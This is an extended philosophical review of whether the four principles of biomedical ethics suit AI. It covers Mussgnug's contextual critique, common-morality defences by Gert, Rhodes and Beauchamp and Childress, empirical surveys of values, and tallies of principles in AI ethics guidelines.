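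Gotterbarn thought computing professionals needed an ethics, but he wanted to limit computer ethics to their professional conduct. According to the textbook chapter *What Is Computer Ethics?*, he co-wrote the 1992 code of the Association for Computing Machinery and led the team behind the 1999 code for software engineers. Mussgnug is wary of even this limited ethics because he suspects that a professional identity based on shared technical work could distance developers further from the fields they work for. Mittelstadt, by contrast, regrets that AI developers are not a single profession and wants to require licences for some of them.

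Mussgnug sees in AI principlism the same habit of treating a new technology as uncharted moral territory. Its adherents took an approach from clinical care and tried to translate it to "the context of AI", as if AI were a place like a hospital. He thinks this does harm in two ways:

- It draws attention to inventing norms and away from the norms that exist. Ethicists debate new principles for AI without first finding out what psychiatrists or economists already require.
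- It gives developers an excuse. If AI has its own ethics, the norms of psychiatry come from outside and need a separate justification, and a developer may think of following them as optional.

In 2021 the researchers Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach proposed that machine learning adopt the methods social scientists use to check their measurements. Mussgnug likes the methods but objects to the idea of importing them into AI, because a model that estimates poverty is already a form of social measurement and already has to meet its standards. He calls treating such existing norms as a discovery "moral Columbusing". He objects to the whole project of transfer for the same reason, that nobody can import a norm into a field where it already applies.

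Mussgnug has more evidence that developers ignore norms than that AI ethics makes matters worse. Neither of his cases involves a developer who disregarded a clinical or economic standard because of an AI guideline. Companies that sold users' data had an obvious commercial motive, and researchers who failed to check a poverty measure may have followed common practice in machine learning. He points out that ignoring context is convenient for developers, who can build medical AI one day and advise on accounting software the next, and for ethicists, who can advise every industry without knowing much about any. Guidelines do not usually encourage such neglect. The European expert group, for example, says in its guidelines that AI should be lawful as well as ethical. His claim that principles *can* contribute to the problem is plausible, but it would take a study of developers to show how often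 they do.

### Medicine, courts and lending

If Mussgnug is right, whether the principles transfer to AI depends on the use. He lists the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress, along with the Declaration of Helsinki, among the norms of medicine. A diagnostic program or a therapy chatbot would come under these principles because it is part of health care, whether or not AI development resembles medicine. Hospitals that use such a program also have the consent procedures and ethics committees that most developers lack.

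However, the principles can fail even in medicine, where they already apply. Ratti's *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) discusses a widely used program that estimated patients' health risks. Its designers used past spending on health care as a measure of illness. This works only for people who can get care when they need it, and the program wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Justice was already an accepted principle in allocating medical care, but the designers also needed to know who goes without treatment and why. This supports Mussgnug's emphasis on context, although it suggests that being governed by the right norms is not enough.

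Mussgnug does not discuss courts or lenders, but the implications for them are fairly clear. People who build sentencing software should start from what criminal courts require, such as that defendants can contest the evidence against them and that the punishment is in proportion to the offence. The medical principles fit sentencing badly because judges sentence people without their consent and do not act mainly for the defendant's benefit. In lending, American law has required lenders since the 1970s to tell rejected applicants the reasons, so developers of credit software had a duty of explanation long before AI4People proposed explicability.

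But a field's norms do not always settle a dispute. COMPAS, a program used in American courts, estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused the program of racial discrimination, which its maker, Northpointe, denied. Ratti recounts that each side relied on a different measure of fairness. Northpointe used calibration, which means that a given score indicates the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica used predictive equality, which means that defendants of every race who do not reoffend are equally likely to be wrongly rated as dangerous. Both sides could claim that their measure followed the courts' norm of treating like cases alike.

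### Bad norms

Established norms can be wrong, as they were in psychiatry, Mussgnug's own example. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, and a developer who followed its manual would have written software to detect it. Caution about new practices can also mislead ethicists. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) describes a couple who decided to conceive a child whose bone marrow might save their dying daughter. Several ethicists condemned them for treating the baby merely as a means, but the practice has since become fairly uncontroversial.

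Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, raised this worry against O'Neill's version of the theory, arguing that norms may survive because they serve the powerful rather than everyone. He added that some technologies do harm without breaking any norm. His example is coal plants, many of which people built before there were norms about the climate. Software that reinforces an existing injustice could likewise pass the theory's test because it breaks no norm.

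Mussgnug answers that he asks for prima facie respect for established norms rather than deference. He accepts that many of them are rooted in racism, sexism or colonialism, and that the arrival of AI can be a good occasion to change them. But anyone who wants to change a norm should first say what is wrong with it, which a developer who has never heard of the norm cannot do. O'Neill gave a more detailed answer in 2023. She says the presumption in favour of a norm should be weaker if the norm is recent, if people understand well what it does, or if circumstances have changed a great deal since it arose. At the end of her procedure, the person judging a technology may also appeal to ethical principles that the society does not accept, and so could still condemn the coal plants.

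These answers deal with the worry, but they also reintroduce general principles. Judging whether a norm of psychiatry or banking is bad requires a standard from outside that field. The Belmont commissioners needed such a standard when they rejected customary disclosure. By Mussgnug's criteria, their principles were moral innovation across several fields, yet he now counts them among the established norms that deserve respect. He does not deny that ethics needs some theory that covers many contexts, and he describes his proposal, integrative AI ethics, as a shift in emphasis. A moderate defender of AI principles might accept most of it, provided that the principles still serve as a check on each field's norms.

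### One model in many fields

General-purpose models raise a different difficulty, because a company that releases a language model cannot know whether the next user will ask for a contract, a translation or a diagnosis. It therefore seems to need principles that hold for all of them. Mussgnug replies that people also move between contexts. A woman may work in a bank, go to church on Sundays and visit friends in the evening, and she must still follow the norms of each setting. He argues that the makers of a general model should likewise respect the norms of every field in which people use it, or justify each exception. He calls this "a tall order but not unreasonable". Companies could design models to adapt to the context, fine-tune separate models for separate fields, or prohibit some uses.

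In *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, published in August 2026, Omri Asscher and Mirco Musolesi look more closely at what such a model would have to do. Most work on AI ethics, they find, assumes one general set of values, although people already use the same model for legal, medical and translation work. They distinguish four things that together determine how a model acts in such work:

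- the professional ethics it has learned, for example about confidentiality between lawyer and client
- its general ethics, such as a concern to prevent harm
- the situation, including what the user has told it
- the priority it gives to professional or general ethics when they conflict

Asscher and Musolesi propose finding out a model's priorities by testing it on a series of nearly identical cases. In one example, a user who wants legal advice reveals in confidence that somebody else may be in danger. The researchers would make the danger slightly more serious each time until the model broke the confidence. If they thought the model had done so too late, they could train it with a reward for acting at the threshold they preferred and a penalty for departing too far from its previous behaviour. The method has not yet produced findings, so it remains open how well current models would do.

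The paper supports Mussgnug in one respect, by showing how little guidance a general list gives a model on translating a hateful text or keeping a client's secret. But it also shows that professional norms are not enough. Legal ethicists disagree about whether loyalty to the client or the rule of law comes first. Ethicists also disagree about whether professional norms should prevail over general ones. The translation scholar Andrew Chesterman holds that any professional ethic must be "subservient to more general or universal ethics", while the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman wrote that professional morality gives professional values a higher place. Asscher and Musolesi take no side, but a company that trains a model in effect has to, because the model will either keep the secret or reveal it.

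Sometimes it is also unclear which context a user is in. Suppose a woman tells a general chatbot that her life feels pointless. She might be using it as a therapist, a friend or a diary, and each use suggests different rules about what the company may do with her words. Van de Poel says social media have blurred contexts in this way and may need new norms.

Prégent argues that contextual integrity cannot properly handle such cases. Nissenbaum judged the logging of web searches by library norms, and concluded that search companies should keep searches as confidential as librarians keep borrowing records. Prégent objects that on Nissenbaum's own theory, library norms have authority because they developed in libraries to serve libraries' purposes, so applying them to a search engine would require a further argument.

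This point seems to count against Mussgnug too. When a company sells its chatbot as therapy, he can say that the company has chosen the context. But anyone who applies a therapist's norms to a general assistant is transferring them from one context to another, and has to defend the analogy just as Floridi and Cowls had to defend theirs with medicine.

### Decisions made before anyone chooses a use

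Developers also make some ethically important decisions before their systems have any particular use. A company that trains a general model must decide whose writing to train it on, which dangers to test for, and whether to publish the model so that anyone can modify it. The norms of psychiatry and banking don't cover most of these decisions. The scalpel comparison is also limited here, because a manufacturer is responsible for scalpels that break, even though robbery with a scalpel is not a problem of medical ethics.

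Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues make a similar point about AI systems that act on their own in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025). People need to know who is responsible for these agents once they are in use and what happens when they make mistakes. The norms of a single field can at best settle this for the agents used in that field.

Mussgnug responds mostly by limiting his claim. He grants that considerations specific to the technology are central to AI ethics, and he sets aside autonomous AI with general, human-level abilities, which he says may well require new moral thinking. In the 2025 version of his paper, he also discusses AI agents but still gives priority to integrating AI into established contexts. He originally justified this focus by saying that the vast majority of work on AI concerned systems for specific tasks. That reason is weaker now that people bring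 legal, medical and programming questions to the same few general models, whose developers make many of the important decisions before any of these uses begin.

One can also agree that AI is the wrong unit for ethics without putting each field first. Stahl (2021), in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI*, thinks that computer ethics and AI ethics both suffer from focusing on one kind of technology. He proposes studying the larger network of organisations, people and systems, which he calls a digital ecosystem.

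### Three kinds of AI ethics

Ratti defends principles in another way, by arguing that some of their critics have mistaken what they are for. He distinguishes three kinds of inquiry, which a bank's mortgage software can illustrate:

- Ethics *and* AI asks whether the tasks and goals of a system fit moral and political commitments that exist independently of it. May a bank automate its mortgage decisions if the software excludes some people unfairly?
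- Ethics *in* AI asks how to build such commitments into the system. Which measure of fairness should the engineers use, and how should they change the data or the model to satisfy it?
- Ethics *of* AI asks how a system and the practices around it change each other. How does the work of a loan officer change when she rarely has to judge an applicant herself?

Ratti classifies most AI principlism as ethics *and* AI. He agrees with Mittelstadt that the similarities between AI development and medicine are dubious, but he thinks the principles can rest on the common morality instead. Critics such as Luke Munn complain that AI principles are too abstract to apply and too weak to enforce. Ratti thinks these critics are judging ethics *and* AI by what ethics *in* AI is meant to do. He compares principles to a constitution, which gives a general direction and leaves communities to write more specific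 standards.

Ratti's distinction is a fair reply to anyone who calls a principle useless because it does not tell an engineer what to program. It answers Mittelstadt only in part, since he doubted whether developers had the institutions to turn principles into standards. Ratti does not discuss Mussgnug, and the distinction would not answer Mussgnug's main objection. A list of principles could give developers the general direction Ratti wants and still lead them to overlook what psychiatrists already require.

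Ratti and Mussgnug differ more about who should write the specific standards. Ratti gives much of this work to ethicists inside technology companies, and admits that they will have to persuade colleagues to accept limits that may reduce profits. Mussgnug would rely more on people who already have standards to apply, such as psychiatrists and development economists. These professionals know the work better, but they usually have no say in how a company trains its model.

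## The reply from common morality and the evidence for it

Ratti's suggestion that AI principles can rest on the common morality is the main philosophical answer to the objection that the four principles belong to medicine. If he is right, nobody needs to transfer them, because they already applied to engineers before AI existed. Mussgnug also thinks the norms developers need are already in force, but he means the norms of fields such as psychiatry or development economics, whereas the common morality of Beauchamp and Childress consists of norms that psychiatrists, economists and programmers share.

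These norms include the duties not to lie, steal, break promises or hurt the innocent. Professions and religions also have particular moralities, whose norms bind only their own members. *Common morality and medical ethics* (2019), a short defence of Beauchamp and Childress, relies on this distinction. The rule that a surgeon must obtain consent before operating belongs to the particular morality of medicine, but it is a specific form of the obligation to respect other people's choices, which binds everyone.

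This shifts the burden of proof to critics. To show that the principles do not apply to developers at all, they would have to find a difference from medicine that releases developers from what they owe other people. The lack of a licensing board does not release them, just as a plumber who has taken no Hippocratic Oath still may not damage a customer's pipes to get more work.

### Recommender systems, courts and classrooms

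Ferdman and Ratti use this reply in a paper on teaching ethics to engineering students. They match each principle to a concern about AI. Respect for autonomy applies to how recommender systems operate, nonmaleficence to the harm AI systems can do, beneficence to whether the systems improve anyone's well-being, and justice to the misuse of risk assessment in courts.

They do not develop these examples, but the reasons for choosing them are clear. A recommender system picks the next video or article for a user, often to keep her on the site. If the software detects that she cannot resist political quarrels, it may show them to her until two in the morning, even though she would have said she wanted to go to bed. A doctor who exploited a patient's weakness to steer her would wrong her in much the same way, and the wrong does not depend on his being a doctor. In court, a program that overestimates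 how dangerous the members of a disadvantaged group are places the burden of its mistakes on them. The Belmont commissioners objected to the Tuskegee syphilis study on similar grounds.

The paper describes two imaginary teachers, Beth and Tom, who could ask their students how the four principles apply to the reward function for a self-driving car's route planning. A reward function is the formula that scores a system's choices during training. A formula that rewarded only short journeys might send heavy traffic past a primary school. Ferdman and Ratti think students can grasp the four principles without philosophical training, and they rely on specification to work out what the principles require.

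They also say that they use principlism "only instrumentally", as a tool for teaching, which limits what their reply can establish. They report Beauchamp and Childress's view that the principles belong to the common morality, but they do not argue for it. Beth and Tom could use the list of principles even if there were no common morality, because it helps students notice problems. But the reply can justify AI principles only if Beauchamp and Childress's view is true.

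Salwén (2021), in *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet*, explains more fully how general norms can apply to a new digital field. He defends the norms of research ethics against the criticism that they give no guidance to internet researchers. In one of his examples, researchers reduced the number of positive posts in Facebook users' news feeds and found that the users then wrote fewer positive posts and more negative ones. Critics of the experiment could appeal to existing norms, since the researchers had manipulated people who had arguably not consented.

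On Salwén's account, many norms for researchers are specifications of the common morality, but he does not think all of them are. Plagiarism is a kind of theft, and fabricating data is a kind of lying. Researchers may accept other norms because these norms help science produce knowledge or fit confident judgments about particular cases. AI principles may also have different sources. Nonmaleficence plausibly comes directly from the common morality. It is harder to believe that people everywhere have long accepted a duty to make software intelligible, so explicability may need the more practical justification that Floridi and colleagues gave it.

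### Gert's rules and the copied program

Bernard Gert also believed in a common morality, although he and Clouser had criticised the four principles for being too vague. He preferred ten rules. In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, he lists five that forbid causing the harms every rational person wants to avoid: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. The other five require people not to deceive or cheat, and to keep promises, obey the law and do their duty.

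Gert separates these rules from moral ideals, such as relieving pain. People can obey the rules towards everyone at once, even while asleep, but nobody can relieve everyone's pain. He concludes that society may punish serious unjustified violations of the rules, but not a failure to pursue the ideals. Much of what Beauchamp and Childress call beneficence is therefore optional on his account. A company whose software helps nobody does nothing immoral, provided it also harms and deceives nobody. So two leading theories of the common morality disagree about whether it includes a general duty to do good, which makes it harder to treat its contents as obvious.

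Gert's theory also includes a procedure for deciding when someone may break a rule. The person deciding first describes the act using only its morally relevant features, such as which rule it breaks, what harms it causes or prevents, and whether there is an emergency. They then compare what would happen if everyone knew that such acts were allowed with what would happen if everyone knew that such acts were not allowed.

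In *Common morality and computing*, Gert (1999) applied his theory to illegally copying software for a friend and thought it was clearly not permissible. Under his procedure, a woman who copies her drawing program for a friend who asks for it breaks the rule to obey the law. There is no emergency, the friend would gain a benefit rather than escape a harm, and he could buy the program himself. The question is then whether an impartial person would want everyone to know that people may break a law whenever this gets a friend something useful. Such permission would cover many things besides software, and few people would want to live with the results. *Bernard Gert's 'Morality' and Its Application to Computer Ethics* (2002) defends Gert's argument against several objections and extends it to other common excuses for illegal copying.

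None of this depends on computing being like medicine, or even on there being a computing profession, since the woman who copies the program may be a schoolteacher.

But copying software is an easy case, because a law already forbids it and the only question is whether friendship is a good enough excuse. Gert accepts that the common morality cannot resolve every issue in computing. Impartial and well-informed people may rank harms differently, as they do over speed limits, which take a small freedom from millions of drivers to prevent some deaths. A company deciding whether its chatbot may discuss drug overdoses faces a similar choice. Refusing might save a few lives, but it would deprive nurses and worried parents of useful information. Gert thinks the common morality rules out some answers in such cases, and people may choose among the rest by voting.

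Gert's tenth rule, "do your duty", makes professions matter again, because by "duty" he means what a person's job or other role requires. A job can add obligations but not immoral ones, so a getaway driver has no duty to help bank robbers escape, and a programmer has no duty to obey a manager who tells her to hide a dangerous fault. But the rule requires much more of a doctor, whose job comes with many recognised duties to patients, than of a developer whose job description mentions only the product. Even on Gert's theory, then, developers may owe users less than doctors owe patients until somebody adds duties to their job.

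### Obligations that people ignore

The reply from common morality defends the content of the principles and gives a justification for them. It does much less to address Mittelstadt's main concerns, which are method and effect. If there is a common morality, it applied to the Tuskegee investigators too, yet they still carried out their study.

The reply may even weaken the case for AI principles. Many people became interested in the four principles because they seemed to have worked in medicine. But if the principles bind everyone, they also bind landlords and car dealers, and nobody cites those trades as successes for principlism. So something besides the truth of the principles must have made doctors take them seriously. The obvious candidates are the institutions that Mittelstadt found missing from AI development.

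The reply does have a practical use. A developer who hears that autonomy and justice are principles of medical ethics may decide that they don't apply to engineering, and the reply removes this excuse. It also lets outsiders criticise an AI company using principles that its staff presumably already accept.

### Rhodes on what makes medicine different

Rhodes (2019), in *Why not common morality?*, denies that the common morality explains medical ethics even within medicine. She is a bioethicist at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, where she gradually came to think that the standard theories did not fit good clinical practice. If medical ethics were only the common morality applied to patients, she argues, doctors and everyone else would have the same duties. She gives seven counterexamples, in which medicine changes ordinary morality in one of these ways:

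- It makes an admirable act compulsory. A woman who sits in a corner with coffee and a newspaper does nothing wrong, but a nurse who does so in a crowded emergency room does. Other people may make decisions by horoscope, while doctors must rely on scientific evidence.
- It forbids what is normally allowed. Most people may pass on gossip, avoid those they disapprove of, and have sex with any consenting adult. Doctors must keep patients' secrets, treat the disreputable as well as anyone else, and refuse patients' advances.
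- It requires what is normally wrong. It is rude to question a stranger about his bowels, and disrespectful to wonder whether another adult is fit to make his own decisions. Doctors have to do both.

In this paper, Rhodes distinguishes a profession from a mere role, although Asscher and Musolesi quote her on the role of medicine. Any adult may become a parent or bake her own cakes, and the duties of such roles come from explicit or implicit promises. Only medical professionals may perform surgery. Society also lets them administer poisons and sometimes treat people against their will, and protects them from prosecution for doing so. Because these powers are dangerous, society demands clear standards for their use.

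Rhodes derives two basic duties from this: to seek trust and deserve it, and to use medical powers for the benefit of patients and society. She justifies more specific duties as ways of achieving or keeping that trust, bringing the total to sixteen. Her list includes justice in allocating medical resources and respect for autonomy, but she holds that doctors owe these as doctors.

Rhodes's examples are weaker than they look, partly because she uses "common morality" interchangeably with the ethics of everyday life. Beauchamp and Childress mean a set of basic norms, which is much narrower than everything people ordinarily feel free to do. A lifeguard who reads a newspaper while somebody drowns does wrong, just as the nurse does, because he took the job and swimmers relied on him. Rhodes accepts this kind of explanation for roles, but she thinks a promise can only turn an ideal into a duty,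 not make a forbidden act required.

Her strongest example is probably the assessment of patients' capacity to decide. She imagines a patient who refuses surgery for a ruptured appendix because he is afraid that aliens will invade him. Doctors may have to overrule him, although ordinary respect means leaving other adults alone. But most people would also stop a confused neighbour from walking into the snow in his pyjamas. Respect for autonomy protects informed choices, and neither man is making one. The common morality can supply the reason to intervene in both cases, while medicine's special powers determine who may operate.

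In *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics*, Childress and Beauchamp (2021) reply that Rhodes misunderstands their theory. For example, she says in her later book that they justify confidentiality by respect for autonomy, but they point out that they also justify it by its consequences, since doctors cannot diagnose and treat patients who do not trust them. *The commonsense case for common morality* (2025) examines all seven counterexamples and finds that each oversimplifies the common morality, misdescribes good medical practice, or does both.

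Even if Rhodes is right, her argument for the sixteen duties would not extend to AI developers as such, because it depends on special powers that society grants to doctors, and people who write software usually need no licence. The four principles could still apply to developers, since Rhodes denies that they explain what doctors owe patients but does not deny that they belong to the common morality. She leaves public policy to the common morality and thinks the morality of ordinary roles is consistent with it. A developer with no licence and no special powers has an ordinary role, so on her view the four principles might suit software engineers better than they suit doctors.

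However, if good doctors are following sixteen professional duties rather than the four principles, their conduct is poor evidence that the principles work. Defenders of AI principles could then no longer cite medicine as a precedent.

Part of her reasoning may also apply directly to AI companies. She argues that doctors need duties of their own because their powers are dangerous and because society has reserved these powers for them. An AI company can have dangerous power that society has not reserved for it, for instance over users who depend on its chatbot for advice. Such companies already need special duties if the danger is what matters, but if the reservation matters, they would need them only once governments reserved some of the work for licensed developers, as Mittelstadt recommends for high-risk systems.

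It would be unwise to copy Rhodes's view of who should write the duties. She thinks that medical professionals must define their own, because only they understand the work well enough. *The commonsense case for common morality* objects that treating medical ethics as a specialised morality shifts power from patients to philosophers in clinical practice. In AI, the same approach would probably shift power from users to the companies that sell the product.

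### A survey of medicine and business

Other critics deny that a common morality exists, and think that searching for one limits diversity and prevents needed moral change. Childress and Beauchamp reject this criticism too. But whether people share certain norms is partly a factual question, and in their book they suggest that researchers investigate it.

In a University of Zurich study, *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?*, Christen, Ineichen and Tanner (2014) reasoned that if the principles belong to the common morality, people should see the corresponding values as highly moral in both medicine and business. They first used the literature, expert interviews and a small survey to collect 14 values that mattered in each field. The medical list included autonomy, nonmaleficence, justice and care, which stood in for beneficence because the German word for beneficence is a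 technical term. The business list included nonmaleficence and fairness but neither autonomy nor care.

In the main survey, 317 people rated the medical values and 247 rated the business ones. Most were students, and only about three in ten had work experience in the field. They saw three examples of each value, such as "avoids putting pressure on others to reach goals" for autonomy, and then placed the value on four six-point scales:

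- moral or non-moral, where a moral value claims to be universally valid and people judge the corresponding actions right or wrong
- community-oriented or self-oriented
- cooperative or competitive
- principle-focused or consequentialist, which depends on whether people who apply the value judge the act itself or its consequences

Ratings on the first three scales tended to go together, while the fourth was only weakly related to them. Christen and colleagues therefore used the first three to sort the values into groups:

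| Group | Medicine | Business and finance |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly moral | respect, loyalty, responsibility, honesty | respect, loyalty, responsibility, fairness, nonmaleficence |
| In between | autonomy, nonmaleficence, care, justice, integrity, professionalism, feasibility | integrity, professionalism, engagement, compliance, transparency |
| Clearly non-moral | cost-effectiveness, reputation, performance | competition, profitability, reputation, performance |

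In medicine, none of the four principles fell in the clearly moral group. Care and nonmaleficence came fairly close, but autonomy was rated so low on all three scales that it almost fell in the same group as cost-effectiveness and reputation. In business, nonmaleficence and fairness were both clearly moral. Nonmaleficence was rated less moral in medicine than in business on all three scales, by roughly 0.4 to 0.8 points.

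Christen and colleagues conclude that their results conflict with Beauchamp and Childress's claim. They suspect that medical teaching is partly responsible. Students encounter the principles mainly in dilemmas, where they have to put one principle ahead of another, and this may make each seem less moral. Students also learn that doctors, such as surgeons, often have to harm patients to help them, whereas a banker who harms a client can't justify it that way.

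This explanation is plausible, but it fits Beauchamp and Childress's view better than the conclusion does. They hold that the principles are prima facie, so they would expect experienced people to think that a good reason can justify harm. A medical student who has learned this still believes that harm needs justification.

The scales also put autonomy at a disadvantage. They define a self-oriented value as one that gives priority to personal goals, personal interests or the individual. Respect for autonomy exists largely to protect individuals from other people's goals, so a person could rate it as self-oriented and still think it wrong to operate on somebody without consent. Christen and colleagues mention that respect and responsibility may have scored higher because they are more general, and Beauchamp and Childress do call their principle *respect for* autonomy. But Christen and colleagues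 doubt that this explains the result, because their participants rated respect and autonomy differently.

The business half of the survey may be more relevant to AI, since companies build most AI systems. It somewhat supports the view that nonmaleficence and justice are not specifically medical. But the business experts did not consider autonomy important enough to include, which is worrying if recommender systems threaten autonomy in particular. The survey is also weak evidence about conduct. Christen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which psychology students valued the four principles but did not seem to use them directly when making decisions.

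### Interviews with oncologists and molecular biologists

Ebbesen and Pedersen (2007), in *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a very different method. They interviewed 12 people in Denmark for about an hour each: four oncologists at a public hospital, four molecular biologists at a public university, and four at a private drug company. The biologists are a useful comparison for AI developers because they work with cells and DNA rather than patients, and some work for shareholders.

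The groups understood the principles differently:

- The oncologists and the company biologists both wanted to help sick people. The university biologists aimed to answer basic research questions, with no particular benefit to patients in mind.
- Oncologists associated nonmaleficence with patients. Biologists thought of the environment, their own health and laboratory animals, and considered patients only implicitly.
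- Both professions thought that one should respect a patient's informed decision. Only the oncologists also saw a duty to help the patient reach one, by finding out what she wanted and making sure she understood.
- Oncologists and company biologists had a broadly utilitarian idea of justice. University biologists cared about how resources were distributed but proposed no particular theory.

Ebbesen and Pedersen conclude that all four principles are reflected in the daily work of Danish physicians and molecular biologists. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the interviewers named the four principles and asked whether they were at stake in the respondents' work. An oncologist could hardly have answered that harm to patients never came up. Ebbesen and Pedersen also applied the categories loosely. One company biologist said that the firm had to make money for its shareholders, should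 also consider the benefit to society, and would suffer in the long run if it behaved unethically. They classified this answer under justice, although much of it is about self-interest.

The differences between the groups may be more informative than their agreement. People who worked far from patients still recognised a duty not to harm, but they tended to apply it to whatever was close to them, such as the chemicals in the laboratory. If developers do the same, they may worry about a fault in their code and overlook the applicant whom a bank turns down because of it. Despite their commercial setting, the company biologists thought about patients more than the university biologists did. Their employer gave priority to ethical evaluation, partly because it feared how consumers and investors would react, though its managers still considered the finances when choosing projects.

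### Who counts as committed to morality

Beauchamp and Childress claim that all persons *committed to morality* accept the four principles, not that everyone does, and neither study tested for this commitment. Christen and colleagues recruited students and professionals and excluded those who had answered carelessly, but someone can answer a survey carefully without being committed to morality. Beauchamp and Childress could therefore reply that the low ratings came from people who lack this commitment.

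However, if researchers counted people as committed to morality only if they accepted the four principles, the claim that all committed people accept them would be true by definition, and no survey could contradict it. A fair test needs some independent sign of commitment, such as keeping promises even when doing so is against one's interests. Researchers should also ask people what they would owe somebody in a particular case, because someone who doesn't think of "autonomy" as a moral word may still be outraged when a company tricks her into a subscription.

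Agreement on the words would not be enough either. Christen and colleagues mention a study of communication with Muslim parents, which concluded that people who disagree can feel committed to principles that seem similar but are quite different. A survey that asked both sides whether they valued beneficence might record a consensus even if each side meant something different by the word.

Even a perfect survey would show only what people believe. If most programmers thought it acceptable to manipulate users, that would not make it acceptable, just as the opinions of the Tuskegee investigators did not justify their study. Salwén gives defenders another way to justify the principles, which is to show that they fit with moral theories and with confident judgments about cases. This is a form of reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust principles and judgments until they cohere, and it does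 not require everyone to agree. Still, Beauchamp and Childress rely on the claim that people share these norms, so they cannot dismiss every unfavourable survey as irrelevant.

Evidence from doctors and business students can't show what AI developers believe, and McNamara and colleagues' experiment with software engineers measured decisions rather than beliefs. A closer counterpart to the Zurich survey would give developers realistic cases without naming the principles, such as whether to release a feature that increases sales by making it hard for users to cancel. The researchers could then ask developers what they think they owe the users, and what they would do if their manager wanted the feature released. The researchers should also put the same cases to users, since a common morality would have to include them.

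## Whether four principles chosen for medicine are the right list for AI and engineering

Engineers might do better with a different list, even if everyone committed to morality accepts the four principles. Beauchamp and Childress selected the four from a larger common morality for use in medicine, and they treat truthfulness and confidentiality as more specific rules that the four support. Someone choosing principles for internet companies might start with promise-keeping, since a company that weakens its privacy policy after people have signed up breaks its word even if nobody is harmed. Ross's seven prima facie duties included keeping promises and making up for past wrongs. If a program wrongly stops someone's housing benefit, the duty to make up for that wrong seems more relevant than a general duty to do good.

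The reply from common morality does not answer this selection objection, which already grants that the principles are universal.

Stahl (2021), in *Concepts of Ethics and Their Application to AI*, gives a reason to expect a gap in the medical list. Biomedical research mostly aims to understand and cure disease, so ethicists usually accept its goal and question only the means. Stahl thinks the goals of technical research can't be taken for granted in this way. He distinguishes AI for efficiency and profit, for social control, and for human flourishing, though these purposes can overlap. A government that wants software to rate its citizens' trustworthiness should have to defend that purpose before anyone discusses how to obtain consent.

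The four principles leave room for that question, because a team that takes beneficence seriously has to ask whom its product will benefit. But the question has little prominence in a list written for medicine, and the European expert group made it less prominent by no longer treating beneficence as a separate principle.

### Computer security and animal research

Other fields borrowed from biomedical ethics before AI did, and most changed what they borrowed. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the *Menlo Report*, which adapted the *Belmont Report* to research on computer security. Researchers who study a botnet, a network of computers that criminals have taken over, may be able to watch or even control thousands of machines, but they usually cannot find out who owns them to ask for consent. The *Menlo Report* kept all three Belmont principles but extended respect for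 persons to people who are affected by the research without being its subjects. It also added a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, which covers legal compliance, transparency and accountability.

In *A principlist framework for cybersecurity ethics* (2021), Paul Formosa, Michael Wilson and Deborah Richards adopted the five principles of AI4People, the four from medicine plus explicability, without adding or dropping any. They worked out what these principles mean for ransomware, attacks that overload a website, system administration, and penetration testing, in which somebody attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

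Beauchamp himself made the most drastic change when he and the philosopher David DeGrazia replaced the four principles with six new ones in *Principles of Animal Research Ethics* (2020). Three concern the benefit to society: there must be no alternative method, and the research must promise a net benefit and be valuable enough to justify the harm. The other three concern the animals: researchers must avoid unnecessary harm, meet the animals' basic needs and respect an upper limit on the harm they inflict. The list omits respect for autonomy, since animals cannot consent, and no longer includes justice as a separate principle. Beneficence and nonmaleficence remain in a much more detailed form.

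Half of this list is about whether the research is worth doing, a question Stahl thinks medicine takes for granted. Many people doubt that harming animals for science is acceptable, so Beauchamp and DeGrazia had to address the purpose of an experiment explicitly. AI seems closer to animal research in this respect than to the treatment of patients.

The animal case shows that one of the two men who selected the four principles thought another field needed a different set. It does not show that AI needs new principles, because people who use software, unlike mice, can consent. Specialties within health care have also expanded the list. According to Adams, critics of explicability have themselves collected examples, including seven principles for public health and ten for global health nursing.

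Both computing frameworks include a principle about accountability. This is some evidence that the four medical principles emphasize accountability too little for computing, though only the Menlo group arrived at its principle independently of AI4People.

### Counting principles in AI guidelines

Defenders of the four sometimes say that AI guidelines have converged on them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, offer the best-known test of this claim. They collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, coded the values in each and grouped the codes under eleven headings:

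| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, access, redress |
| Nonmaleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, common good |
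| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half. Of those five, only justice and nonmaleficence are among the four medical principles. Beneficence appeared in just under half of the documents, and autonomy in about two out of five. A review for the Council of Europe (2020) covered 116 documents and found growing agreement on the same five principles.

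When guidelines do mention beneficence, they rarely define it. Jobin and colleagues found that companies tended to emphasise benefits to customers, while other documents named society, humanity, the planet or "all sentient creatures". One suggestion was that a company could prove beneficence through customer demand, but harmful products such as cigarettes are also in demand.

A larger review, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), found 17 principles in 200 documents from 37 countries. The five most common were transparency, reliability and safety, justice, privacy, and accountability. Justice was the only one of the four medical principles among them.

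But nonmaleficence probably did not become less popular. Jobin and colleagues counted safety and security as part of it, whereas Corrêa and colleagues put them under a separate heading and combined the rest of nonmaleficence with beneficence. A defender of the four principles could instead combine headings, putting privacy and safety under nonmaleficence, and transparency and accountability under explicability. AI4People's five principles would then cover nearly everything at the top of both lists. We can't tell from the counts whether the ideas should be grouped this way.

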